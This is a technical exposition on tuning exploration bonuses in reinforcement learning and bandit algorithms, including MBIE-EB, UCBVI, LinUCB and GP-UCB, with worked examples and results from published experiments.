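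In practice the loss may not matter. Kolter and Ng tested BEB and MBIE-EB on a chain of five states with two actions, where the learner's chosen action is swapped for the other one 20 percent of the time. The horizon H was 6, which made the theoretical value of β 72. They tried a wide range of values for each algorithm, and 2.5 worked best for both. In 500 runs of 5,000 steps, BEB with β = 2.5 did better than MBIE-EB with the same value, and much better than BEB with β = 72. Getting stuck on an inferior policy was not a serious problem on this chain.

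The bonus sizes help explain the results. With five states and two actions, 5,000 steps allow an average of 500 trials of each action in each state.

| Trials | MBIE-EB, β = 2.5 | BEB, β = 2.5 | BEB, β = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.14 |

After 500 trials, BEB with the theoretical β still has a slightly larger bonus than MBIE-EB, even though BEB's bonus shrinks at a faster rate. BEB was also sensitive to strong but wrong prior beliefs. A strong prior acts as many imaginary trials, which shrink the bonus before the learner has any data, and when the prior is wrong, they also give the learner a poor model.

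For bandits, Chen and Lu (2023), in *Little Exploration is All You Need*, replace the square root in the UCB bonus with a power τ of at least ½, so the bonus is (α ln t / N)^τ. When τ is above ½, the bonus shrinks faster with N than UCB's does, but it still grows with t. They prove that regret is logarithmic if α is above a threshold. For τ = ½, the threshold is 2σ², the critical multiplier for ordinary UCB with normally distributed rewards. For τ = 1, it is σ²/Δ, which depends on the gap Δ.

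With σ = ½ and a gap of 0.1, the threshold for α at τ = 1 is 2.5. With α = 2.5, the bonus in round 10,000 is 0.23 for an arm tried 100 times and 0.023 for one tried 1,000 times. Ordinary UCB at its critical multiplier gives bonuses of 0.21 and 0.068. The learner therefore has about the same incentive to explore an arm after 100 trials, but much less after 1,000. If the gap is 0.01 instead, the threshold rises to 25, and with α = 2.5 Chen and Lu can only guarantee regret of about T^0.9.

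In Chen and Lu's simulations, which used up to 1,000 arms, powers above ½ gave lower regret than ordinary UCB, and the advantage grew with the number of arms. But they set α as a multiple of the threshold, which they calculated from the true gap. A designer who doesn't know the gap has to choose a larger α to be safe. They report that this does little harm when τ is above ½.

### A passage that does not exist

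In all these algorithms, the learner gives up an optimistic belief after enough trials contradict it. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) describes an MDP in which this never happens. The MDP has two states, and the learner starts in the first, where it has two actions with different rewards, both below the maximum. Neither action leads to the second state, but the learner doesn't know that. An optimistic learner assumes that it could stay in the second state forever and receive the maximum reward there.

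Suppose the actions give rewards of 0.5 and 0.4 and the maximum reward is 1. After n attempts without reaching the second state, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a passage is about 3/n. After a million failures, that is three in a million, which implies an expected wait of more than 300,000 steps. But if the learner maximizes long-run average reward, a finite wait has no effect, because the average is over infinitely many steps. A passage with any positive probability therefore gives an average of 1, so the learner chooses whichever action might lead to the second state according to its estimates, even if that action's immediate reward is only 0.4.

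More data doesn't help, because no number of failures can distinguish a very small probability from zero. Neither does a smaller confidence interval, as long as it still includes some positive probability. Ortner compares this with the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that scientific hypotheses be open to refutation.

Discounting removes the problem, because a reward that is far enough away is worth almost nothing. Suppose the learner has ruled out a passage through the action that gives a reward of 0.5, but still thinks the other action might lead to one. With γ = 0.95, searching for the passage is worthwhile only while its assumed probability is above about 1 percent. The learner gives up after about 280 failures, when the upper end of the interval for that probability drops below this threshold. With γ = 0.999, it gives up only after about 15,000 failures, and the number grows without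 limit as γ approaches 1. Episodes of fixed length have a similar effect, since searching for a passage isn't worthwhile if the learner is unlikely to find it before the episode ends.

R-MAX maximizes average reward but avoids the trap through its visit threshold. Once the learner has tried an action often enough, it assigns zero probability to any transition it has never seen. To set the threshold, the designer has to know the mixing time, which indicates how small the important transition probabilities might be. Without that knowledge, any threshold will be too low for some MDP in which the passage exists but is very rare.

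Telling the learner to ignore states it has never visited isn't enough, as Ortner's second example shows. The learner now starts in the better-looking state, and both of its actions there lead straight to the other state, from which it cannot return. It has tried only one of these actions, so it can still believe that the other action would have let it stay and earn the maximum reward, and it keeps looking for a way back forever.

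Other algorithms assume the problem has no such dead ends. Auer and Ortner's UCRL, which, like MBIE, plans with the most favourable MDP in its confidence intervals, originally required that the learner keep visiting every state whatever policy it follows. A later version requires only that, from each state, the learner can reach every other state under some policy. The learner can then always reach the better state it is looking for.

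### Optimism about everything at once

Even when the learner can refute each optimistic belief, the beliefs may be far too optimistic when combined. Osband and Van Roy made this argument against UCRL2, the later version of UCRL. In their simplest example, the learner makes no decisions. In each episode, it moves to one of many equally likely states and collects a reward there. The reward is 1 in half the states and 0 in the other half, so the average reward is ½.

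Suppose there are 100 such states and the learner has seen 1,000 episodes, about ten for each state. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average reward over all the episodes plus 0.04 is a 95 percent upper bound for the expected reward. A learner that computes a bound for each state separately has to add 0.39 to each state's average. Since it is optimistic about all 100 states, its estimate of the expected reward is also 0.39 too high, ten times as much as necessary. In general, the excess grows with the square root of the number of states. The true mean of any one state could plausibly be near the top of its interval, but it's practically impossible for all 100 to be there, because independent errors partly cancel out.

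A learner that allows for the worst plausible error at every step of an H-step episode adds up H allowances, although the total error should grow only like √H.

Posterior sampling avoids this accumulation. It is Thompson sampling for MDPs. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) credits the idea to Strens and proves regret bounds for it. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one complete MDP from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that MDP. Some states look better in the draw than they are, and others look worse. The learner keeps the same draw until the episode ends so that it can carry out a plan of many steps.

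Osband and Van Roy compared the methods on their chain, with up to 100 states and ten million episodes. They measured how many episodes a learner needed before its average regret per episode fell to 0.1. For a chain of N states, this number grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³ for posterior sampling, so doubling the length of the chain multiplies the learning time by about 32 for UCRL2 and by about 8 for posterior sampling. For a variant that adds separate random noise to the value of each action in each state, the number grew roughly as N⁴. Posterior sampling found the best policy in every run.

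They also tested whether UCRL2 and other optimistic algorithms only needed smaller confidence sets. They multiplied the widths by 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, which for a UCB bonus would mean dividing ρ by about 11, 100, 1,100 and 10,000. Smaller sets sometimes sped up learning, but learning time still grew at the same rate with chain length. With the smallest sets, some runs never found the best policy. A single factor shrinks every state's allowance by the same proportion, so it can offset the accumulated excess at one problem size but not at all sizes.

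Osband and Van Roy expected that someone could design confidence sets without this excess. But they doubted that a learner could use those sets to find the most favourable MDP in reasonable time, because the corresponding calculation is known to be intractable for some bandits whose arms share features.

### UCBVI and tighter bonuses

Azar, Osband and Munos replied a year later in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Like MBIE-EB, UCBVI adds bonuses during planning, so it takes about as much computation as solving a known MDP. They analysed it for episodes of H steps with known rewards.

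UCRL2 must allow for error in the whole list of transition probabilities, which gets longer with the number of states, whereas UCBVI's bonus covers only the error in one number, the expected value of the next state. The simpler version of UCBVI uses a bonus of 7HL/√n, where L is a logarithmic factor, and reduces the regret bound from HS√(KT) to H√(SKT), ignoring logarithms, with T now the total number of steps.

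The other version also removes most of the excess that builds up over time. The main part of its bonus is

√(8LV / n),

where V is the variance of the estimated values of the possible next states. If the next state hardly affects future reward, the learner needs almost no bonus, however little it knows about where the action leads. V also can't be large at every step. A learner that falls into a worthless state has lost all its remaining value and can't lose it again in the same episode. As a result, the variances along an episode add up to at most the variance of its total reward, which is no more than H². For H = 10, this limits the sum of the ten standard deviations to about 32, whereas ten separate worst cases would give 100.

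With this bonus, regret grows at most on the order of √(HSKT), which matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound for any algorithm. On a chain of 50 states with 50 steps per episode, this bound is 50 times smaller than UCRL2's, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the bound takes this form only once T exceeds about H³S³K, which is 31 billion steps for that chain.

The constants matter in shorter runs. In a version of RiverSwim with five states, ten-step episodes and a million steps in total, the simpler bonus of 7HL/√n with δ = 0.05 is larger than the highest possible total reward until the learner has tried an action about 21,000 times. UCBVI caps its values at that highest total, so until then the learner can't distinguish the action from one it has never tried, much as in R-MAX with a very high threshold.

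Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, re-examined the proofs to find the smallest bonuses they would support. They reduced the 7 in the simpler bonus to 2, which lowers the 21,000 trials to about 2,100. In the version based on variance, they replaced the 8 under the square root with 4 and made similar cuts in the other terms. On a five-state RiverSwim, this smaller bonus reduced regret by a factor of 1.87 on average over four runs, without weakening the learner's guarantee. That is close to the factor of 2 expected in a long bandit game, where dividing the bonus by √2 halves ρ.

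They also tested MVP, a 2024 algorithm whose regret has the best possible order for games of any length, whereas UCBVI's does only after a long initial period. MVP's proof requires much larger constants. On RiverSwim, MVP's regret was still growing linearly at the end of the experiment, while both variance-based versions of UCBVI had clearly levelled off. In small random MDPs with three states and three actions, MVP and UCBVI with the original simpler bonus began to level off only in the runs of a million episodes.

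In *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022) obtained the optimal order without a separate bonus. Their Bayes-UCBVI keeps a distribution of beliefs about each action's value, as posterior sampling does, but uses a high quantile of it instead of a random draw. The spread of the beliefs adapts to the variance automatically. To keep the quantile optimistic, the learner starts with imaginary transitions to a fictitious state that gives twice the maximum reward, similar to the one in R-MAX. For 10,000 episodes, the theory requires more than 150 such transitions for every action in every state.

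In their experiments, Bayes-UCBVI did about as well as posterior sampling. The best worst-case regret bound they could cite for posterior sampling was about √(HS) times UCBVI's, although posterior sampling usually does better in practice.

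## LinUCB: recommendation when options share features

A news site that treats every article as a separate arm has to learn about each one from scratch, and an article may be old by the time it has done so. In a linear bandit, trying one option also gives information about others. The learner describes each option by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same d unknown weights for every option. With 1,000 articles and ten features, it has to learn ten numbers instead of 1,000.

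### The bonus for an unfamiliar direction

LinUCB is the standard optimistic algorithm for this problem. It estimates the weights by ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls them slightly toward zero, and picks the option with the highest value of

estimated reward + α√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

Here x is the option's list of features, and V is a d-by-d matrix that records how much evidence the learner has about each combination of features. V starts with a constant λ, often 1, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each trial of an option adds xxᵀ to it. The width α sets the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the α of interval estimation.

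Suppose there are two features, politics and sport, and the site has shown one purely political article 99 times. With λ = 1, V now has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the bonus for an article with features (x₁, x₂) is α√(x₁²/100 + x₂²).

| Article (politics, sport) | Times shown | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99 | 0.10α |
| another with (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10α |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.61α |
| (0, 1) | 0 | α |

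The second political article gets the same small bonus as the first, although nobody has seen it. If the site now shows the mixed article once, the sports article's bonus drops from α to 0.86α.

If every option has a feature of its own, data from one option doesn't inform the estimates for the others, and the bonus becomes α/√(N + 1). Here α² replaces ρ ln t, so the critical multiplier of ½ for separate arms corresponds to an α of about 2.1 in round 10,000. But users often keep α constant, in which case the bonus of a neglected option never grows.

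### The Yahoo! experiment

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB and tested it on Yahoo!'s front page. The page highlighted one article from a small pool that editors refreshed every hour, and a click counted as a reward of 1. This problem is a contextual bandit because the learner receives information about the current user before it chooses an article. Li and colleagues condensed more than 1,000 facts about each user, such as age, location and past reading, into six features. Five measured how closely the user resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant.

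In one version of LinUCB, each article had its own six weights, so a click on an article changed its predicted click rate for similar users but didn't change the predictions for other articles. A second version added 36 features that combined user and article features, with weights shared by all articles.

Testing such an algorithm on old data is difficult because the log shows only whether a user clicked on the article that the site displayed. Li and colleagues solved this by using a log in which the site had chosen articles at random. Their replay method runs the algorithm on each logged visit in turn. If the algorithm chooses the article in the log, it learns from the recorded click or non-click. Otherwise, the method discards the visit and leaves the algorithm unchanged. With K articles, each visit has a 1/K chance of a match whichever article the algorithm chooses, so the retained visits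 are a fair sample of live traffic, provided that users behave independently of one another.

This wastes a lot of data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011), Chapelle and Li put the average pool on this page at around 20 articles, which would leave about 1.8 million of the 36 million visits in Li and colleagues' main comparison.

They first chose α using data from a separate day with 4.7 million visits. As α increased, the click rate during learning often rose and then fell. The algorithm explored too little to find the good articles when α was very small, and kept showing articles it could already have ruled out when α was very large.

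They then ran each algorithm once on a later week, with its parameter fixed. They split the traffic into a part where the algorithm explored and a part where the site just showed the article with the highest current estimate. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice.

| Algorithm | While exploring | Using the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.33 | 1.60 |
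| UCB, no features | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| ε-greedy, weights for each article | 1.31 | 1.77 |
| LinUCB, weights for each article | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| LinUCB, some weights in common | 1.66 | 1.73 |

LinUCB's headline gain over ε-greedy without features was 12.5 percent. Most of this came from the features, since ε-greedy gained 10.8 percent when it used them too. Optimism made a larger difference while the algorithms were exploring, but that advantage was less stable. When Li and colleagues retuned the algorithms to learn from only a fifth of the data, ε-greedy with separate weights reached 1.53 while exploring, compared with 1.38 for the corresponding LinUCB.

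Common weights helped most when data were scarce. With 1 percent of the data, LinUCB with common weights reached 1.48 when the site used its estimates, compared with 1.38 for LinUCB with separate weights and 1.23 for ε-greedy without features.

### Why the theoretical width is so large

Li and colleagues derived a width of 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is 2.4 for a 5 percent chance of error, and warned that it might be too large in practice. But the derivation covers a single prediction and assumes that the rewards are independent given the options shown. LinUCB breaks that assumption because it chooses what to show based on earlier rewards.

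The standard theory requires a valid confidence set, here an ellipsoid around the estimated weights that, with high probability, contains the true weights in every round. When the ellipsoid contains them, each round's regret is at most twice the bonus, by the same reasoning as for separate arms. The bonuses can't stay large for long, because every trial shrinks the bonus in the direction tried. This limits total regret to the order of d√T ln T, while no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of d√T.

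The width that makes the set valid is

β = σ√(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + T/(dλ))) + S√λ,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and S is an upper limit on the length of the list of weights. For large T, β grows like √(d ln T). With ten features, 10,000 rounds, σ = ½, S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 5.3, and with 100 features it is 11.8. The d comes from covering all the weights at once, and the ln T from data that depend on earlier results. If the learner had fixed its choices in advance, a width of the order of σ√d, about 1.6 for ten features, would be enough.

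Users rarely follow this formula. As Ding, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Syndicated Bandits*, they don't know σ or S. The formula also gives a width large enough for the worst set of options and the worst weights, and most problems are easier. Hsu, Kveton and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization*, compared widths on random problems with 100 options and ten features. Average regret was 342 with the theoretical width and 49 with the best smaller one. Regret had a single low point as the width varied, which makes the best width easy to search for. A search using 50 simulated runs was enough to reduce regret to 76. However, the search needs sample problems like the ones the learner will face, and a width that does well on average may do badly on an unusual problem.

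A smaller width doesn't always help that much. Ding and colleagues tested LinUCB with 100 options and five features over 10,000 rounds. When the options kept the same features, regret was 365 with the theoretical width and 357 with the best of 21 constant values. When the features changed every round, regret was 583 with the theoretical width and 313 with the best constant value. But these are averages of five runs, and the regret with the theoretical width varied so much between runs that its average has a standard error of about 230. Choosing the best of 21 values afterwards also makes the tuned version look better than it should. Ding and colleagues complain that many papers report only such a best result, which nobody could have achieved without knowing the outcome.

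Their own remedy is a second bandit algorithm that chooses α in each round and learns which values bring the most reward. They proved that with n candidate values and T rounds, this adds at most about 2.6√(nT ln n) to the regret of the best value. For 21 candidates and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 2,100, several times the regret they measured for LinUCB, so it becomes useful only in much longer games.

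Chapelle and Li found a case where more exploration was better. They used real users and advertisements from a display-advertising system but simulated the clicks. The largest of the three widths they tried (0.5, 1 and 2) gave the lowest regret.

### Regret without a valid confidence set

A width well below β makes the standard argument fail, because the set no longer reliably contains the true weights. Even so, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, proved that LinUCB can still work. Their result applies when the learner may choose any point in a smoothly curved region, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, with no flat faces or corners. For any fixed α above zero, regret is then, with high probability, at most of the order of

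((α² + β²)/α) · √(dT),

multiplied by a constant that depends on how unevenly the region curves. Since β² grows only like ln T, this bound is sublinear, which means that the average regret per round goes to zero. With separate arms, too small a multiplier makes regret grow faster with T, but here a small α only makes the bound larger by a constant factor. The bound is lowest at α = β. Halving or doubling α raises it by 25 percent, and dividing or multiplying it by 16 makes it eight times as large.

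When the options form a disc of radius 1, the curved edge makes LinUCB explore. Suppose the estimated weights are (1, 0). A greedy learner would play the point (1, 0) and learn nothing about the second weight. LinUCB can tilt its choice by a small angle φ. Because the edge is round, this lowers the estimated reward by only about φ²/2, and it raises the bonus because the learner has explored the second direction less. If V is diagonal with entries v₁ and v₂, tilting raises the total of estimated reward and bonus when v₂ is below about α√v₁.

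With α = 1, v₁ = 10,000 and v₂ = 50, the best tilt is about 7 degrees. The learner keeps tilting until v₂ reaches about 100, or about 10 if α = 0.1. This threshold rises as v₁ grows with every round, so the learner always returns to the neglected direction eventually. Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved more generally that the evidence about even the least explored direction of a ball grows at least in proportion to α√t.

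The same picture roughly explains both parts of the bound. The regret in a round is about half the squared angle between the point played and the best point. Deliberate tilts bring v₂ up to about α√T and add regret proportional to α√T. Errors in the estimate add at most about β²/v₂ of regret per round, for a total proportional to β²√T/α. A smaller α therefore reduces the regret from tilts but increases the regret from estimation errors.

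Ben Yahmed and colleagues also ran simulations on a ball in ten dimensions, with β = 20, 16,300 rounds and 48 runs per setting. Regret grew like √t for all six widths they tried, from β/256 to 2β. It was lowest at β/4, about 40 percent below the regret at β, even though the true weights lay outside the set in about three quarters of the rounds at that width. The best α is probably smaller than β because the estimate's error rarely gets close to β, its upper limit, so the second source of regret is usually well below its bound. The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the best value, because the nearest widths tested were β/16 and β, and all runs used the same weights.

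### A corner where a small width fails

If the learner chooses from a finite list, such as a list of articles, or from a region with corners, a small change in the weights usually leaves the best option unchanged, unlike in a smoothly curved region. The optimistic weights can then shift toward an unfamiliar direction without changing which option the learner chooses.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an example in two dimensions. The learner may choose any point of a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, ½) and (0, −½), and the true weights are (¼, 1). The best choice is the corner (0, ½), which has a mean reward of ½, while the corner (1, 0) has a mean reward of ¼. LinUCB always plays a corner. With λ = 1, the initial bonus is α for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and α/2 for the other two corners, so LinUCB starts with (1, 0) or (−1, 0).

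The learner's estimate for (1, 0) soon settles near ¼. These rewards give no information about the second weight, so the estimate for (0, ½) stays at 0 and its bonus stays at α/2. If α is 3/16, the total for (0, ½) is about 0.09, which is less than ¼, so the learner doesn't try it. Since α is constant, the bonus never grows. Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that when the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of ⅛, any α up to 3/16 keeps the learner on the long corners throughout the game with a probability of at least 49 percent. In that case, it loses at least ¼ per round, or at least 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

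For 10,000 rounds and a 5 percent chance of error, the standard formula gives a β of about 1.6 for this problem. At that width, the initial bonus for (0, ½) is 0.8, so the learner soon tries it. At β/4, which was the best setting on the ball, the bonus is 0.2 and the learner nearly always gets stuck. A designer who tunes α on one set of options can't assume that the same fraction of β is safe on another.

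Ben Yahmed and colleagues don't claim that curvature is necessary, only that it is enough for their proof.

### Options that are worth trying only for what they teach

A valid confidence set prevents this kind of failure, but it doesn't make optimism efficient. An optimistic learner picks an option only if it might be the best. In a linear bandit, a learner can lose less reward overall by trying an option it knows is bad, because the result gives information about the good ones. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved that an optimistic algorithm can therefore do worse than the best possible algorithm by an arbitrarily large factor.

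One of their examples has three options and true weights of (1, 0). The noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1.

| Option | Features | Mean reward | Loss per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Near-best | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Informative | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Playing the best option soon gives the learner a good estimate of the first weight. The near-best option would be better if the second weight were above ½, so the learner has to rule that out. Doing so with the informative option takes about 8 ln T trials and loses 8 ln T in reward. The near-best option also gives information about the second weight, but its second feature is only 0.02, so each trial gives just 0.0004 times as much information as a trial of the informative option. Using the near-best option alone would take 20,000 ln T trials and lose 200 ln T in reward.

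An optimistic learner with a width of √(2 ln T), about the smallest that a long game allows, stops playing the informative option once its upper bound falls below 1, which takes about 2 ln T trials. By then the second weight could still be as high as 1, so the near-best option still looks as if it might be worth 1.01. The learner therefore collects the remaining evidence from the near-best option, losing about 150 ln T in reward. A larger α doesn't solve the problem, because the learner would try the informative option more often but would also need proportionally more evidence to rule out the near-best one.

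The general proof covers confidence sets with a squared width of up to c ln T for any constant c. When the near-best option has features (1 − ε, 8cε), the best possible regret is 128c² ln T for small ε, while an optimistic algorithm's regret is at least of order (1/ε) ln T. Lattimore and Szepesvári argue that Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, since it almost never draws weights under which the informative option is best.

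They also constructed an algorithm that reaches the best possible rate. It tries a few options to estimate the gaps, calculates which combination of trials would rule out every inferior option with the least loss, and runs those trials. If the estimates later change too much, it discards its data and switches to UCB. They call this strategy "extraordinarily naive" and don't recommend it for short games. The weakness of optimism also takes a long time to matter in this example. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that played the near-best option every time would lose only 100, while one that tried the informative option 8 ln T times would already lose 74 from those trials.

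### When varied users make greedy choice sufficient

With α = 0, LinUCB becomes a greedy learner. It can get stuck on a fixed list of options, but differences among users may provide the exploration without a bonus. For example, a site that recommends sport only to people who seem to like it still has readers of many ages and places, and their clicks correct its estimates.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when this is enough for two arms that each have their own weights. Their condition, covariate diversity, is roughly that when any linear rule splits the users in two, the users on each side still vary in every direction. The learner can then learn all of an arm's weights from whichever users its current estimates assign to that arm. Under this condition and standard assumptions about the users, the greedy learner's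 regret grows only logarithmically, as slowly as any algorithm can achieve. Without the condition, or with more than two arms, the greedy learner still succeeds with some probability but may have linear regret.

Since a designer may not know whether the condition holds, Bastani and colleagues proposed Greedy-First. It starts greedily, checks whether the estimates are improving as fast as they should, and switches to an exploring algorithm if they aren't. Exploring only when necessary is attractive in medicine, where it may be unethical to give a patient a treatment that currently looks worse.

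If all options have the same weights, less variety is needed. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, added a little random variation to the options' features in each round. They proved that a greedy learner that updates its estimates in batches then matches the best possible regret, averaged over the prior distribution of the weights, up to factors that grow like powers of ln T. This holds even if the same option is best in every round. The random variation makes the data varied enough to simulate a shorter run of any other algorithm, so the greedy learner has at least as much information as that algorithm would have after the shorter run. The guarantee weakens as the variation shrinks.

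The greedy algorithm has also done well in experiments. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 data sets, in which it had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. In Chapelle and Li's advertising test, greedy choice had a regret of 5.0 percent, compared with 32 percent for random choice, and they suggest that changes in users and pages provided some exploration. But LinUCB with a width of 2 had a lower regret of 4.1 percent, and Thompson sampling with a narrowed distribution reached 3.7 percent.

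Having varied users doesn't help the site learn about an article it never shows. In the version of LinUCB with separate weights for each article, a new article starts with an estimated click rate of zero. With α = 0, the site would never show it as long as some other article had a positive estimate. This probably explains part of the low click rate at very small α, since the page gets a new pool of articles every hour.

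## GP-UCB: tuning expensive experiments

LinUCB assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but many experiments don't fit that assumption. For example, an alloy may get harder as the oven gets hotter, up to some temperature, and then get softer. If each trial takes a day, an engineer also can't run thousands of them. Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding a good setting in few trials. These methods fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next setting. Materials scientists, drug designers and programmers who tune machine-learning systems all use them.

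### Predictions with a margin of error

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the results at all settings as jointly normally distributed and highly correlated at nearby settings. A function called the kernel gives the correlation. Under the common squared exponential kernel, the results at two settings a distance r apart have a correlation of e^(−r²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ reflects how quickly the user expects the results to vary. The model uses the trials so far to give every untried setting a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ.

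GP-UCB, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, tries the setting with the highest value of

μ + √β_t · σ.

Here β_t sets the size of the bonus in round t, much as ρ ln t does for separate arms.

Suppose the oven temperature runs from 0 to 1, ℓ is 0.2 and the measurements have no error. Before the first trial, every setting has a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first trial, at 0.5, gives a result of 1. A setting whose correlation with 0.5 is c now has a prediction of c and a standard deviation of √(1 − c²).

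| Temperature | Prediction | Standard deviation | Total, β = 0.25 | Total, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 2.12 |

Of these two settings, the learner chooses the safe one when β is 0.25 and the uncertain one when β is 4. The choice switches when β is about 1.25.

With β = 0, the learner would repeat the trial at 0.5 forever, because no other setting has a higher prediction. In general, such a learner refines the first local peak it finds. With a very large β, it always samples where the model is most uncertain. The standard deviations depend on where the trials were but not on their results, so this learner could choose all its trials in advance. It would learn the function well, but it would keep sampling poor regions, and its regret would grow linearly.

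### The schedule for β_t

Srinivas and colleagues first assumed that the true function is a random draw from the model. The chance that a given setting's true value is more than √β·σ from its prediction is then at most e^(−β/2). For all the predictions to be this accurate in every round, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to share out δ among the settings and rounds. With D settings, this gives

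β_t = 2 ln(D t² π² / 6δ).

While the intervals hold, the regret in round t is at most 2√β_t·σ, by the same argument as for separate arms. The standard deviations can't stay large, because a trial at an uncertain setting yields a lot of information and the total is limited. With γ_T for the most information that T trials can yield (unrelated to the discount factor in MDPs), the regret is at most

√(C T β_T γ_T),

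where C depends only on the noise. For the squared exponential kernel with d adjustable quantities, γ_T grows only like (ln T)^(d+1), so the average regret per round goes to zero.

Their simulations used functions with a length scale of 0.2, 1,000 settings between 0 and 1, and 1,000 rounds, with δ = 0.1. Over those rounds, β_t rises from 19 to 47 and the multiplier √β_t from 4.4 to 6.9. The theorem's guarantee is weak for a run of this length. By a rough calculation, γ_T is about 25 and the bound is about 1,600, which is more than the loss of about 1,000 from choosing settings at random.

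The schedule still gave competitive results, averaged over 30 functions, but cross-validation showed that dividing β_t by 5, which makes the bonus 2.2 times smaller, improved them. Srinivas and colleagues remark that they had not optimized the constants in their bounds. Another likely reason the original bonus was too large is that the proof adds up the chances of error for 1,000 settings, although the estimates for neighbouring settings are usually right or wrong together. A grid of a million settings would raise β_t by 14 without making the function any harder to optimize.

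When the settings vary continuously, the schedule also depends on d, the number of quantities to adjust. Each tenfold increase in t adds about 9.2(1 + d) to β_t, which is about 55 when d = 5.

They also tested GP-UCB on temperature readings from 46 sensors in a building and traffic speeds from 357 sensors along a Californian highway. They compared it with expected improvement, an older rule based on the average gain over the best result so far, and with other methods, such as always choosing the highest prediction or the highest uncertainty. On the temperature data, GP-UCB and expected improvement clearly beat the other methods. On the traffic data and the simulated functions, a rule that maximizes the probability of an improvement did as well as those two.

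### A length scale that is too long

In these tests, the model used the correct length scale, which describes how quickly the function varies. Suppose the engineer with the oven instead assumes a length scale of 2 when the right value is 0.2. The trial at 0.5 gave a result of 1, and a second trial at 0.4 gives 1.1. Models with these two length scales now make different predictions for a temperature of 0.9.

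| Assumed length scale | Prediction at 0.9 | Standard deviation | Total, β = 4 | Total, β = 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 2.02 | 6.77 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

With the longer scale, the model treats two nearby trials as strong evidence about the whole range. Even with a β of 47, the total at the point 0.9 stays below the 1.1 the engineer has already measured, so the engineer would miss a peak there at this stage. β would have to be nearly 800 times as large to give the same bonus as the right model. A β that looks cautious may therefore be too small, as can happen when the noise level is misjudged in separate arms.

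Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) show in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* that estimating the length scale from the results may not help. Their example is a nearly straight line with one narrow bump, which contains the maximum. The usual kernels assume that a function varies at a similar rate everywhere, so trials on the straight part make a long length scale look nearly certain. The intervals then exclude the true function, and GP-UCB keeps sampling a local peak.

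Their remedy, A-GP-UCB, gradually shortens the length scale, which widens the intervals and restarts exploration. The user doesn't need to know the true length scale, but the regret can be large until the assumed one is short enough. A scale that starts ten times too long and shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t reaches the right value only in round 22,000. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore also propose shortening it whenever the estimated regret falls below a preset curve, a sign that the search has converged. Shortening it too far wastes trials, since halving the length scale multiplies the bound on γ_T by 2^d for the squared exponential kernel. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) gives a method with a regret bound closer to the optimum when the user knows only an upper limit on the length scale.

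### Drawing β at random

If the model is right, the learner can use a smaller β and still keep a guarantee by drawing β at random in each round. Berk, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Randomised Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound for Bayesian Optimisation*, using a gamma distribution with an adjustable scale θ. A larger θ means more exploration. In round 100, their formula gives an average β of about 19 for θ = 0.5 and 41 for θ = 8.

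The best θ depended on the function. On Dropwave, a two-input test function that rewards exploration, the best value found averaged 0.85 with θ = 8 and 0.76 with θ = 0.5. On Alpine 2, a five-input function that rewards exploitation, it averaged 43 with θ = 8 and 92 with θ = 0.5. Each average is from only ten runs, but the difference on Alpine 2 is several times the reported error.

Berk and colleagues' derivation requires β to grow with the number of points in a grid over the settings, but their final formula omits that number, so their proof doesn't support values this small. In *Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound with Tighter Bayesian Regret Bounds*, Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama (2023) extended the analysis to a wider class of distributions for β and found a better one. For D settings, their β is 2 ln(D/2) plus a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with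 a mean of 2.

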